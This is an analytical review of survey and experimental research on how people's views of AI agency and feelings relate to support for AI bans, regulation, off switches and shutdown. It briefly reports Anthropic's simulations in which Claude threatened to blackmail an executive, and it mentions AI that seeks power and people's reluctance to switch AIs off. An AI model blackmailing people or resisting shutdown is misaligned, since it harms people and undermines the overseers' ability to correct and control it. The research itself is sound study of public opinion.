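No published survey appears to have tested perceived agency and perceived experience as separate predictors of support for regulating AI. The closest evidence is from 2023, when Americans who saw more mind in language models, as measured by a single score, were less supportive of bans. Most research on regulation has instead measured perceived risk and trust, and both are clearly related to support.

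### Mind and caution in the AIMS supplement

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more mind to language models trusted AI more, felt more positive about it and saw it as less of a threat. They were also less cautious about AI, meaning they gave less support to the same three bans as in the Corion experiments.

Fear of extinction, perceived harm and support for the bans tended to go together, as did perceived mind, trust, positive feelings and concern about how people treat AI. People who scored high on one of these clusters tended to score low on the other. Agreement that AI should be subservient to humans had no clear relation to either cluster, so it seems to be distinct from support for a ban.

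The mind score combines 14 capacities, including feelings, self-chosen goals and benign traits such as upholding human values, so it can't show which perception goes with less caution. The benign traits could account for the whole link between perceived mind and lower caution. Given the published correlation, people who think AI chooses its own goals could be more supportive of bans than others, less supportive or no different.

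### Perceived risk and trust

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the same survey to study who supports regulation. To measure support for slowdowns, they used three questions, which asked whether people supported public campaigns to slow AI development, supported government regulation that slows it, and opposed such regulation (scored in reverse). To measure support for bans, they averaged answers to three other questions, about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI. On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowdowns and 4.71 for bans.

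The measure of perceived risk combined the three usual questions about harm with one about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. The questions on trust in AI covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. Those on trust in companies included whether developers put safety over profits and can control what they create. Those on trust in government were mostly about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

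The researchers then used two regression equations to predict support for slowdowns and for bans, controlling also for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. They estimated the equations together, using seemingly unrelated regression, because people who want slowdowns tend to want bans too (the correlation is 0.64). Separate regressions would have given the same coefficients, since both equations had the same predictors, but joint estimation makes it easier to compare the coefficients for slowdowns with those for bans.

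These are the standardised coefficients before and after the researchers added perceived risk:

| Predictor | Slowdowns, before | Slowdowns, after | Bans, before | Bans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not reliable) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
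| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowdowns and bans. Among people with the same levels of trust and similar backgrounds, those who saw one standard deviation more risk were about half a standard deviation more supportive of slowdowns. The difference was slightly larger for bans. People who trusted AI were less supportive of both. Adding perceived risk to the model reduced the coefficients for trust in AI by at least half, probably because people who trust AI also see less risk in it.

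Even the full model left more than half the variation unexplained. People who wanted slowdowns more than the model predicted also tended to want bans more than it predicted (the two prediction errors had a correlation of 0.37), so some factor missing from the model must be related to both outcomes. Perceived agency could be one such factor. The same respondents had rated language models on all 14 capacities, but the full model did not include agency or experience as a predictor.

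### The missing comparison

Three studies come close to testing agency and experience as separate predictors of support for regulation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 mock jurors divided the fault for several accidents between an AI and the people and companies involved, then rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they themselves used. The share of fault they gave the AI correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The study did not measure support for regulation, and a juror who blames an AI may or may not want new laws.

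The Corion experiments measured perceived autonomy, perceived sentience and support for bans in the same people. But participants rated an imaginary assistant, and their ratings mostly reflected the description they had just read. Pauketat and colleagues designed the experiments to compare those descriptions, not to explain why people disagree about regulation.

*World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* analyses 2,401 responses to the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys. It includes both perceived mind and support for policies, but uses them to predict a third set of answers, people's forecasts of how humans would treat sentient AI.

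A regression that includes both perceptions could produce quite different results from two separate correlations. Bullock and colleagues' figures for trust in government show such a difference. People who reported more trust in governments on a single question were *less* supportive of slowdowns (a correlation of −0.28), but they also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people who trust those want fewer restrictions. Among people with equal trust in companies and AI, those who trusted governments more were slightly *more* supportive of slowdowns (0.09).

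The same thing could happen with agency and experience. Suppose that a survey found these correlations, which are invented:

- perceived agency and perceived experience: 0.6
- perceived agency and support for regulation: 0.20
- perceived experience and support for regulation: 0.05

With two predictors, the standardised coefficient for each is its own correlation with the outcome, minus the part that it would owe to the other predictor, divided by one minus the square of the correlation between the predictors:

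Agency: (0.20 − 0.6 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.17 / 0.64 ≈ 0.27

Experience: (0.05 − 0.6 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.07 / 0.64 ≈ −0.11

Among people who see the same amount of agency in AI, those who see more experience tend to want less regulation, even though perceived experience has a slight positive correlation with support overall (0.05). The overall correlation is positive because people who see feelings in AI usually see agency in it too. Given the correlations between the two perceptions (0.6) and between agency and support (0.20), this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 between experience and support, which is higher than the actual 0.05. A researcher who looked only at the separate correlations would conclude that experience hardly matters and would underestimate how strongly agency is related to support.

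Detecting such a pattern would take a large sample. With 1,000 people, the typical chance error in each coefficient would be about 0.04, small enough to distinguish −0.11 from zero. With 200 people, about as many as in the mock-juror study, the error would be about 0.09, and a coefficient of that size could easily be due to chance.

It would also take reliable questions. In the mock-juror study, the two questions about agency had a reliability of only 0.60, compared with 0.92 for the two about experience. If the invented correlations were those between people's true views, questions with these reliabilities would shrink the coefficient for agency from 0.27 to 0.17 and the one for experience from −0.11 to about −0.03. Unreliable questions about agency don't fully separate people who see more of it from people who see less, so some of agency's positive effect would be attributed to experience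 and hide experience's negative effect.

Perceived experience also varies too little in some samples to predict much. In the mock-juror study, 66% of participants rated their AI systems zero for both pain and pleasure. Ladak and colleagues concluded from earlier research that people differ more in how much agency they see in AI than in how much experience. A weak correlation between perceived experience and support for regulation might mean only that most people gave the same answer.

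Finally, the researcher would have to decide whether to control for perceived risk. If people who see agency in AI want regulation because they think AI is dangerous, controlling for perceived risk would remove most of the effect of perceived agency. Running the regression with and without that control would show how much of the link depends on perceived risk.

Pauketat and colleagues made the answers to the AIMS supplement public, so researchers could start by dividing the 14 capacities into groups and using each group to predict support for slowdowns and bans. Opinions may have changed since 2023, but the results would still be more informative than a single score for perceived mind.

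### Other explanations for the correlations

Even a well-designed regression would not establish what causes what. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that seeing more mind in AI might make people less cautious, or that caution might make people less willing to see a mind in it. Someone who dislikes chatbots, for example, may call them mindless to dismiss them. The same doubt applies to the link between perceived risk and support for regulation.

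Changes over time provide some evidence against the idea that seeing more mind in AI calms people. In the 2023 supplement, people who saw more mind in AI felt less threatened by it, but Anthis and colleagues found that average perceived mind and average perceived threat both rose between 2021 and 2023. However, ChatGPT came out between the two waves, and news about it could have raised both averages without changing the link between perceived mind and perceived threat.

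Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes. Bullock and colleagues asked people separately whether they supported and whether they opposed regulation that slows AI down, which makes it possible to check for this. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. If people had answered consistently, average opposition would have been 3.10. People therefore agreed slightly too strongly with both statements, by about 0.15 points each.

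Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, is small on average, but some individuals may acquiesce much more than others. Anyone who agrees with everything will score high on both perceived risk and support for bans, because neither measure includes a reversed question. The measure of support for slowdowns includes one, which partly offsets the tendency. Acquiescence could therefore help explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans more strongly than support for slowdowns, though frightened people may simply prefer bans. Bullock and colleagues tested whether a single factor could account for most of the variation in their survey. It explained 37%, but they describe the test as only suggestive.

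Acquiescence can't explain the negative correlations. People who agree with everything would say both that they trust chatbots and that they want bans, which would push the correlation between trust and support for bans upwards. Someone who favours the high end of every scale would also report seeing more mind in AI and supporting more bans. Perceived mind and trust may therefore be more strongly linked to lower support for bans than the measured correlations indicate.

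Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, also can't explain the public's support for regulation in general. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of approaches to the most advanced AI, so they couldn't agree with both. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and even a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The wording of the options could still have influenced the results.

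Familiarity with AI is probably the most plausible alternative explanation for why people who see more mind in AI tend to be less cautious about it. Frequent users tend to see more mind in AI, as the poll of people who use it for companionship found, and they may also be more relaxed about it. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Americans who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI with subjective experience and less likely to think it would be more dangerous than other AI. Frequent use could therefore produce a negative correlation between perceived mind and support for bans even if neither affects the other.

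Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that any effect of exposure to AI and to stories about it is closely tied to trust. In the first version of their model, people with more exposure were less supportive of slowdowns (a coefficient of −0.16). When the model included trust, the coefficient was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Their table for the final model, which adds perceived risk, gives 0.16, but this is probably a misprint, because the same coefficient and test statistic appear in the row for trust in government, and an almost identical model gives −0.03.

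Knowledge of AI seems to be associated with more support for regulation, and use of AI with less. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that American adults who knew more about what AI can do were more supportive of strong regulation and more likely to recognise AI's risks. A survey that combined questions about use and knowledge into one measure of "familiarity" could therefore find no relation. Researchers would need to measure the two separately to rule out familiarity as an explanation for the link between perceived mind and caution.

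### Newer surveys

The largest recent study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, people who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as a low risk, after controlling for country, demographics and other attitudes. People who knew a lot about AI scored 0.26 points higher than those who knew little, which is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's result.

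In the newer survey, trust in government and in technology companies had no reliable relation to support, unlike in Bullock and colleagues' study. The two studies' questions may explain much of the difference. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans, which companies have a particular reason to resist, while the newer survey asked only whether AI requires regulation. Bullock and colleagues' measure of trust in government also relied heavily on whether people thought governments *can* regulate AI, and people who think regulation would work have more reason to support it. When they replaced this measure with the single question about trust, the coefficient for trust in government in the full model of support for slowdowns fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

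People who expect AI to have a negative impact are also more likely to say the government has done too little to regulate it. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, 83% of those who expected a very negative impact said this, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Many people therefore want more regulation without being pessimistic about AI. Neither this survey nor the seven-country survey included a question about whether people saw AI as having goals or feelings.

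A German telephone survey from June 2023 came somewhat closer to asking about agency, by including the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the interviews with 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect directly related answers and the probability of each answer depends on the answers that point to it. They used software to infer most of the arrows from the data, but these arrows do not establish causes.

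People who feared uncontrollable AI were more likely to say that the EU's planned AI rules were not strict enough. Among those who strongly agreed with a statement expressing this fear, 48% said so, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether individuals gave this answer, according to a calculation from the probabilities published by Cremaschi and colleagues. They report that fear explained 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the rules, but that figure probably describes how much of the variation in their network model's predictions depends on fear.

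The same fear had almost no relation to whether people wanted legal requirements for AI, accounting for 0.4% of the variance by the researchers' measure. Support was already at 90%, which left little room for fear to raise it. If fear affects support only through opinions of the EU rules, as the network implies, the published probabilities suggest that about 91% of the most fearful people supported legal requirements, compared with 88% of the least fearful.

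People can also fear that AI will become uncontrollable without thinking that it has goals of its own. Those who strongly agreed that AI would spread false information were about three times as likely to strongly fear uncontrollable AI as those who strongly disagreed (56% against 19%). Many respondents may have been thinking of a technology that society can't manage, and a flood of fake news could be uncontrollable in that sense.

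## Does the answer depend on the kind of control?

Perceived agency and experience may affect support for some kinds of oversight but not others. Oversight can mean banning a certain kind of AI, having governments check the companies that build AI, or stopping or altering a system that already exists.

### Bans on building certain kinds of AI

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 69% of Americans supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Other publications from the project give different figures for the sentience ban. Pauketat and colleagues report 62%, from the main AIMS survey in April and May 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 70%, which is probably the same supplement result as the 69%, rounded differently.

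Both surveys used the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", and both excluded people who answered "No opinion", so neither the wording nor the denominators explain the gap between 62% and 69%. With roughly 1,000 answers in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point difference.

The rest of the questionnaire did differ. Pauketat and colleagues describe the main survey's framing as moral and the supplement's as about risk and safety. In the supplement, people answered the questions about danger before most of the questions about what AI deserves. If the framing explains the gap, thinking about danger makes people more willing to ban sentient AI than thinking about its welfare does. But people weren't randomly assigned to the two questionnaires, and the supplement ran slightly later, from May to July.

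Leaving out people without an opinion makes support look higher. In 2021, an average of 15% chose "No opinion" on the questions about bans. If the same share did so in 2023, about 59% of all respondents in the supplement and about 53% in the main survey supported the sentience ban.

| Survey | Sample | People left out of the percentage | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, late 2021 | National | No opinion | 58% |
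| AIMS, April–May 2023 | National | No opinion | 62% |
| AIMS supplement, May–July 2023 | National | No opinion | 69% |
| AIMS, late 2024 | National | No opinion | 66% |
| AIMS, late 2024 | Prolific | No opinion | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | Prolific | Neutral answers kept in | 31% |

Support for the ban in the main survey rose by eight points between 2021 and 2024. The share of Americans who thought sentient AI already existed did not rise, so growth in that belief does not explain the increase.

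The sentience ban is also no more popular than bans that have nothing to do with an AI's feelings. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids. Many people may dislike all three technologies. The ban on smarter-than-human AI concerns ability, which people distinguish from having a will. The supplement had no question about banning AI that chooses its own goals, so it can't show whether people object more to agency or to experience.

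Dreksler and colleagues found far less support for a ban when they asked about AI with subjective experience. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban it and 41% disagreed. More people supported voluntary restraint, with 41% agreeing that developers should never choose to build such AI and 31% disagreeing.

Part of the difference from AIMS comes from the answer options. AIMS respondents had to lean one way or say they had no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer, and 28% of their participants took neither side. If those people are excluded, support for the government ban rises to 43%. Their participants also came from Prolific, where support for the AIMS ban was 57%, so a gap of about 14 points remains.

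Differences in wording may explain the rest. The AIMS researchers defined sentience by "happiness and suffering", while Dreksler and colleagues' definition of subjective experience also covered seeing and hearing. Participants in Dreksler and colleagues' survey could also express concern by agreeing with milder measures. Of these participants, 66% wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, and 85% wanted developers to start adding safeguards now.

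People can think that experience makes AI more dangerous without wanting a ban. Most respondents (59%) agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14% disagreed. Each person saw a random seven of 14 statements, so not everyone answered both the danger and ban questions. Assuming the groups who saw each statement were alike, at least 28% of the public considered such AI more dangerous but did not support a government ban. Dreksler and colleagues could not tell whether people wanted controls to protect humans, to protect AI, or out of general caution.

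Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 63% of likely voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. The institute found a smaller shift for local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. If a question mentions only a ban, respondents have to imagine the alternative, and people who see different kinds of mind in AI may imagine different alternatives.

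### Safety checks and the off switch

In the same poll, 86% of the 1,007 likely voters agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", while 6% disagreed and 9% were unsure. This is one of the highest levels of support for any control on AI. Agreement hardly differed between Democrats (88%), independents (86%) and Republicans (83%).

The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but it also has a position. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which announced results from an earlier poll, it said that voters are worried about AI and "want lawmakers to act". Its choice of questions therefore deserves a close look. For most proposals, the June poll included an argument against. For the off switch and two related statements, it did not:

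| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Argument against included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | No |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 84% | 7% | No |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% | 8% | No |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI companies | 70% | 14% | Yes |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
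| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

An opponent could have pointed out that attackers might misuse the off switch, or that hospitals might depend on the system when someone turns it off. These missing objections may not explain the whole gap, because the proposals differ in substance too. The order of the questions may also have raised support for the off switch. In the published questionnaire, the off switch comes right after the two statements about control, one of which asserts "a serious risk of losing control". A voter who has just agreed with that would find it odd to reject an off switch.

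The institute recruited voters from online panels that people choose to join. Its report says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. That is reassuring about the panels, but YouGov used the same wording, so the comparison can't show whether the wording was fair.

Other organisations have found broad support for controls without confirming the 86% figure. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults conducted a week later, with some recruited through randomly chosen addresses. The poll covered a requirement to publish safety test results. In Germany, Cremaschi and colleagues found that 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, so near-unanimous support is not limited to one American pollster's results.

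The closest comparison is Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026*, which included a rule requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for crises. In an earlier round, people had supported this and five other policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The two groups may have differed in the strength of their support. But if people who aren't worried about catastrophe also want a kill switch, the fear that AI will pursue its own plans can't be the main reason for its popularity.

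### What is left for mind perception to explain

When nearly everyone agrees with a statement, there is little disagreement for differences in how people see AI to explain. Suppose half the voters see a lot of agency in AI and half see little. Even if everyone who rejected the off switch or was unsure belonged to the second half, 100% of the first half and 72% of the second would agree, a gap of 28 points. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% supported the government ban, so the gap there could be as large as 62 points.

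This limit applies to perceptions that divide the public roughly in half. A rare belief could still strongly affect the views of the people who hold it. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17% of Americans thought that sentient AI already existed. If the same share of likely voters believed this, and all 6% who opposed an off switch were among them, about a third of those who held this belief would oppose one. The poll had no question about sentience, so nobody knows whether the true share is close to that.

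Age differences are only weak evidence that sympathy for AI lowers support for the off switch. Among voters under 35, 74% wanted the off switch, 12 points below the overall figure, and younger users of AI companions are more likely than older ones to say that AI cares about them. But younger voters were also 15 points less supportive of requiring companies to submit their models for government review, which doesn't harm an AI. They seem to be less worried about AI in general, since 41% of them were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 and over.

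Researchers could learn more from questions that divide people. Almost anyone can support having an off switch. Fewer might agree that a company should use it on a system that millions rely on, or erase a system that shows signs of distress. Perceived experience is more likely to affect answers about erasing such a system than answers to the question in the poll.

### Switching off, reprogramming and punishing AI

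Experiments in which people can switch a machine off give different results from the polls. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which the robot Nao begged to stay on. The 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week and answering its questions. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked.

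Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left Nao on. Nao made no plea to the other 42, and one of them left it on. The plea raised the share who left the robot on from 2% to 30%.

People's explanations reflected the will and the fear that Nao had expressed. One participant left Nao on because it "does not want to be switched off", and another felt sorry for it because it was scared. Others were curious what it would do next, or worried about pressing the wrong thing.

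Horstmann and colleagues also varied how Nao behaved before the plea. With some participants, it joked, said it loved sunshine and talked about looking forward to its birthday. With others, it only recorded their answers. The study found no reliable difference in how many people left each version on, although more people should have spared the chatty one if appearing to have feelings were enough to protect a robot. But only 14 people in the whole experiment left the robot on, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

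Among people who did switch off a pleading Nao robot, those who had met the machine-like version hesitated longer, for an average of 14 seconds compared with 6 for the others. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the robot's earlier behaviour. If so, some of the hesitation came from surprise rather than sympathy.

Leaving Nao on also had no downside, since the robot threatened nobody. People may behave differently when someone in authority tells them to act. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave the robot the strongest electric shock when the experimenter insisted, although many were uncomfortable and showed compassion. An operator shutting down a dangerous AI would normally have both an instruction and a good reason.

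Newer research suggests that people can be reluctant to harm an AI without believing that it feels. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In each round, they could harm it for a small bonus. It vividly simulated suffering if they did and expressed gratitude if they refused. Participants generally doubted that AI can suffer, yet on average they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds, giving up the bonus in the rest. They also became less willing to harm it over the game.

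People might refuse because they feel sympathy, because they dislike reading about pain, or because they don't want to see themselves as cruel. None of these reasons requires believing that AI can feel, so a survey question about that belief may miss much of the reluctance. But harming an AI for pocket money is very different from shutting it down for safety, and we can't tell from the game whether the same people would hesitate if the AI were dangerous.

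Caviola's *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that people predict their own emotional reactions poorly and may underestimate how convincing a human-like AI could be. This is a reason to be careful with opinions that people form in the abstract. The voters who endorsed an off switch, for example, might hesitate to use it if a machine were pleading with them.

Attachment may matter as well. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) mentions a study of the companion chatbot Replika in which users felt guilty about causing its "death". In the paper's own experiment, with 1,163 people, each of 11 features made harming an AI seem more wrong, so no single perception is likely to explain all of that concern.

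People seem less troubled by reprogramming. In the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues found more support for research safeguards that protect sentient AI than for the view that reprogramming such AI without its consent is wrong. Most respondents also agreed that AI should be subservient to humans. People may see reprogramming as closer to repair than to killing, even though it could completely change an AI's goals, which a shutdown might leave intact.

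As for punishment, people do not appear to think that feelings excuse an AI. A strong majority of Dreksler and colleagues' participants agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be held accountable for its actions. The survey did not ask about an AI without experience, so the result can't show whether feelings make people more or less willing to punish. Participants might also have taken "accountable" to mean that someone should correct the AI without wanting it to suffer.

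### Could perceived experience support a ban but weaken later control?

People who believe AI could suffer have a reason to stop companies from creating it, but once it exists, they also have a reason not to switch it off, erase it or rewrite its goals. People who fear an AI's plans but think it feels nothing don't have that reason to hesitate. Attributing experience to AI could therefore raise support for oversight before a system exists and lower it afterwards. The loss of support would be most serious if a ban failed and the system turned out to be dangerous.

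Researchers have tested the first part of this argument. In the Corion experiments, describing an AI as sentient increased moral consideration for AI but had no consistent effect on support for bans, including one on sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues did not ask whether anyone should be able to shut Corion down. Horstmann and colleagues measured whether people would switch a robot off, but did not separate the effects of its apparent fear and its apparent will. None of these experiments measured both support for a ban and willingness to shut a machine down in the same people.

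Survey evidence offers little support for the second half. In the 2023 supplement, people who cared more about how AI is treated were not clearly less likely to say that AI should be subservient. In 2021, Americans were more willing to ban the creation of sentient AI than to ban its use for labour without its consent, although Pauketat and colleagues point out that some may have found the word "consent" strange when applied to a machine.

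People can also care about a being's welfare and still control it closely, as pet owners do. Dreksler and colleagues' participants tended to agree that AI with subjective experience should receive the kind of care people give to pets, but were least willing to grant it autonomy or civil and political rights. Pauketat and colleagues draw a bleaker comparison with farmed animals. People acknowledge that these animals can suffer but don't give them the protection that this seems to call for.

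One contrary result is that 49% of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed that an AI with subjective experience should have "computing rights", a category that included maintenance, access to energy and self-development. A right to energy would be hard to reconcile with an operator's freedom to cut the power, and a right to self-development could conflict with reprogramming. Many participants probably had not thought about those consequences, and their answers could change if a researcher explained that granting these rights might mean leaving a dangerous system running.

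Fear of AI could also reduce sympathy for it. In the 2023 supplement, people who supported bans more tended to care less about how AI is treated. The researchers had found no such correlation in 2021. The difference may be due to the questions, which were about the treatment of *sentient* AI in 2021 and of AI in general in the supplement. Someone could want to prevent sentient AI from existing, and want people to treat it well if it did exist, but feel that today's chatbots deserve no such care.

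To test this directly, researchers would describe the same AI to all participants, but as sentient to some and not to others. Participants would say whether companies should be allowed to build more like it, whether the government should test it, and whether its operator may pause, retrain or erase it. If the conflict is real, those told the AI is sentient should be more supportive of a ban and less supportive of erasing the AI. The researchers would also need to tell half of each group that the AI had become dangerous, because sympathy for a harmless machine is a poor guide to what people would allow in an emergency.

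## Do messages about AI change these opinions?

A message about AI can change people's opinions of it within an hour, but the message's claims seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. In a 2026 experiment, people who read that language models "think" and people who read about their "mechanisms" had much the same opinions afterward. People who read about catastrophic risks became more pessimistic. Apart from the Corion experiments, no published test appears to have varied how much agency or experience a message attributes to AI and then measured support for regulation.

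### Human-like wording

Critics of AI journalism often object to anthropomorphic language, wording that gives human capacities to a machine, such as "the model thinks", arguing that it exaggerates what AI can do and distorts policy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes readers' opinions.

The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific between January and May 2026, and analysed answers from 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, then answered questions again. Most participants read articles that explained either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon.

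The researchers wrote two versions of each set of articles. To make the less human-like version, they replaced verbs that people associate with humans, and they presented AI as a tool that someone uses:

| More human-like | Less human-like |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommender systems are "smart engines" | Recommendation systems are "complex sets of algorithms" |
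| "AI is crafting content" | "AI is being used to produce content" |

The questions produced 13 measures of opinion. They covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses were that the wording had an effect and that it had none. A Bayes factor of 8 for no effect means the data were eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as they were if it had one. The researchers treated values below 3 as inconclusive.

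When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 |
| Confidence in safety testing | 8.0 |
| Responsibility of the AI itself | 7.3 |
| Risk of losing control | 7.1 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 1.8 |

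The two results for responsibility are relevant to the worry that people who see an AI as an agent will blame it and excuse its maker. The articles that described AI in more human-like terms repeatedly presented it as acting on its own, but their readers did not shift blame from developers to the AI.

The evidence about language models alone is weaker. The results favoured no effect on seven measures and were inconclusive on the other six, which included the risk of losing control. Hou and colleagues also found no good evidence that wording matters more for one technology than for the other.

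A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues assumed that effects would typically be around half a point on a five-point scale. Data can favour no effect over a half-point effect and still be compatible with a much smaller one. For language models and safety testing, halving the assumed size reduced the Bayes factor from 3.1 to 1.7, which is inconclusive.

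Hou and colleagues had 718 people read the four main sets of articles, so the typical chance error in comparing the two wordings is about 0.07 standard deviations. They would probably have missed an effect as small as the one that autonomy had on perceived harm in the largest Corion experiment (0.11). They also point out that people encounter anthropomorphic language repeatedly, and that small effects might accumulate over years.

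The experiment did not measure support for regulation, bans or any other control on AI. The researchers also counted many kinds of wording as anthropomorphic, from seeing and feeling to thinking, wanting and deciding, so if the more human-like version had changed opinions, they could not have told whether the wording about agency or about experience was responsible. The US National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry funded the work.

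Hou and colleagues also did not ask readers how much of a mind they saw in AI. The wording may have changed that perception without changing opinions about risk, or changed neither. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) provides some evidence for the second possibility. In that study of 529 people, readers attributed similar mental capacities to language models whether the news story they read used human-like or computational metaphors.

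### A text about danger

The other 97 participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment read about the dangers of AI. Their articles came from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report of warnings by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The researchers included this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

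Messages about AI could change some of these opinions. After the messages, participants viewed AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and were less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of 37). The evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they gave to users and developers.

Hou and colleagues found no clear change in this group's fear of losing control after reading, but this result is misleading because the statements about control were different before and after. People first judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and then more alarming ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept.

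The other groups answered the same questions, so they offer a better comparison. This table, calculated from the published averages, shows how answers changed on five-point scales:

| Opinion | Danger articles | Language-model articles | Recommendation-system articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Testing can make AI safer | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |

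Agreement that humans may lose control fell much less among people who read about danger than among the others, so the danger articles probably did make people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been. The comparison also strengthens the other two results, because opinions in the remaining groups moved slightly in the opposite direction.

The table contains another sign that content matters more than wording. Readers of the articles about language models ended up nearly 0.4 points more worried about control than readers of the articles about recommendation systems. One of the later statements was that AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands. Both versions of the language-model articles claimed that nobody fully understands these models, so readers may simply have believed it.

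People can lose confidence in safety testing without opposing it. Someone who doubts that tests work might want stricter tests, a slowdown or a ban, or might decide that regulation is hopeless. Hou and colleagues' questions can't distinguish these reactions.

The danger articles also described AI as having a good deal of agency. Readers learned that an AI's goals might drift from their original purpose, and that an AI might seek power by hacking systems or gaining resources. But they also read about serious harms and Hinton's concern that AI could flood the internet with false information. Any of this could have made them more pessimistic.

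After reading, this group may also have used more anthropomorphic language themselves when describing a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is below their own threshold of 3. The result is inconclusive unless the decimal point is a misprint for a comma and the true figure is 2,671.

### Machines, tools and companions

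Explicit claims about what an AI is like can change how much mind people see in it. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned most of their 470 participants to watch one of three videos before answering questions about the capacities of language models. All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same explanation of how models learn from data.

The first video presented language models as machines that "simply predict what word comes next". The second presented them as tools for jobs such as summarising text. The third presented them as companions, and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The remaining participants watched no video.

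Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, first analysed the answers using the division into body, heart and mind that Weisman and colleagues had proposed. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

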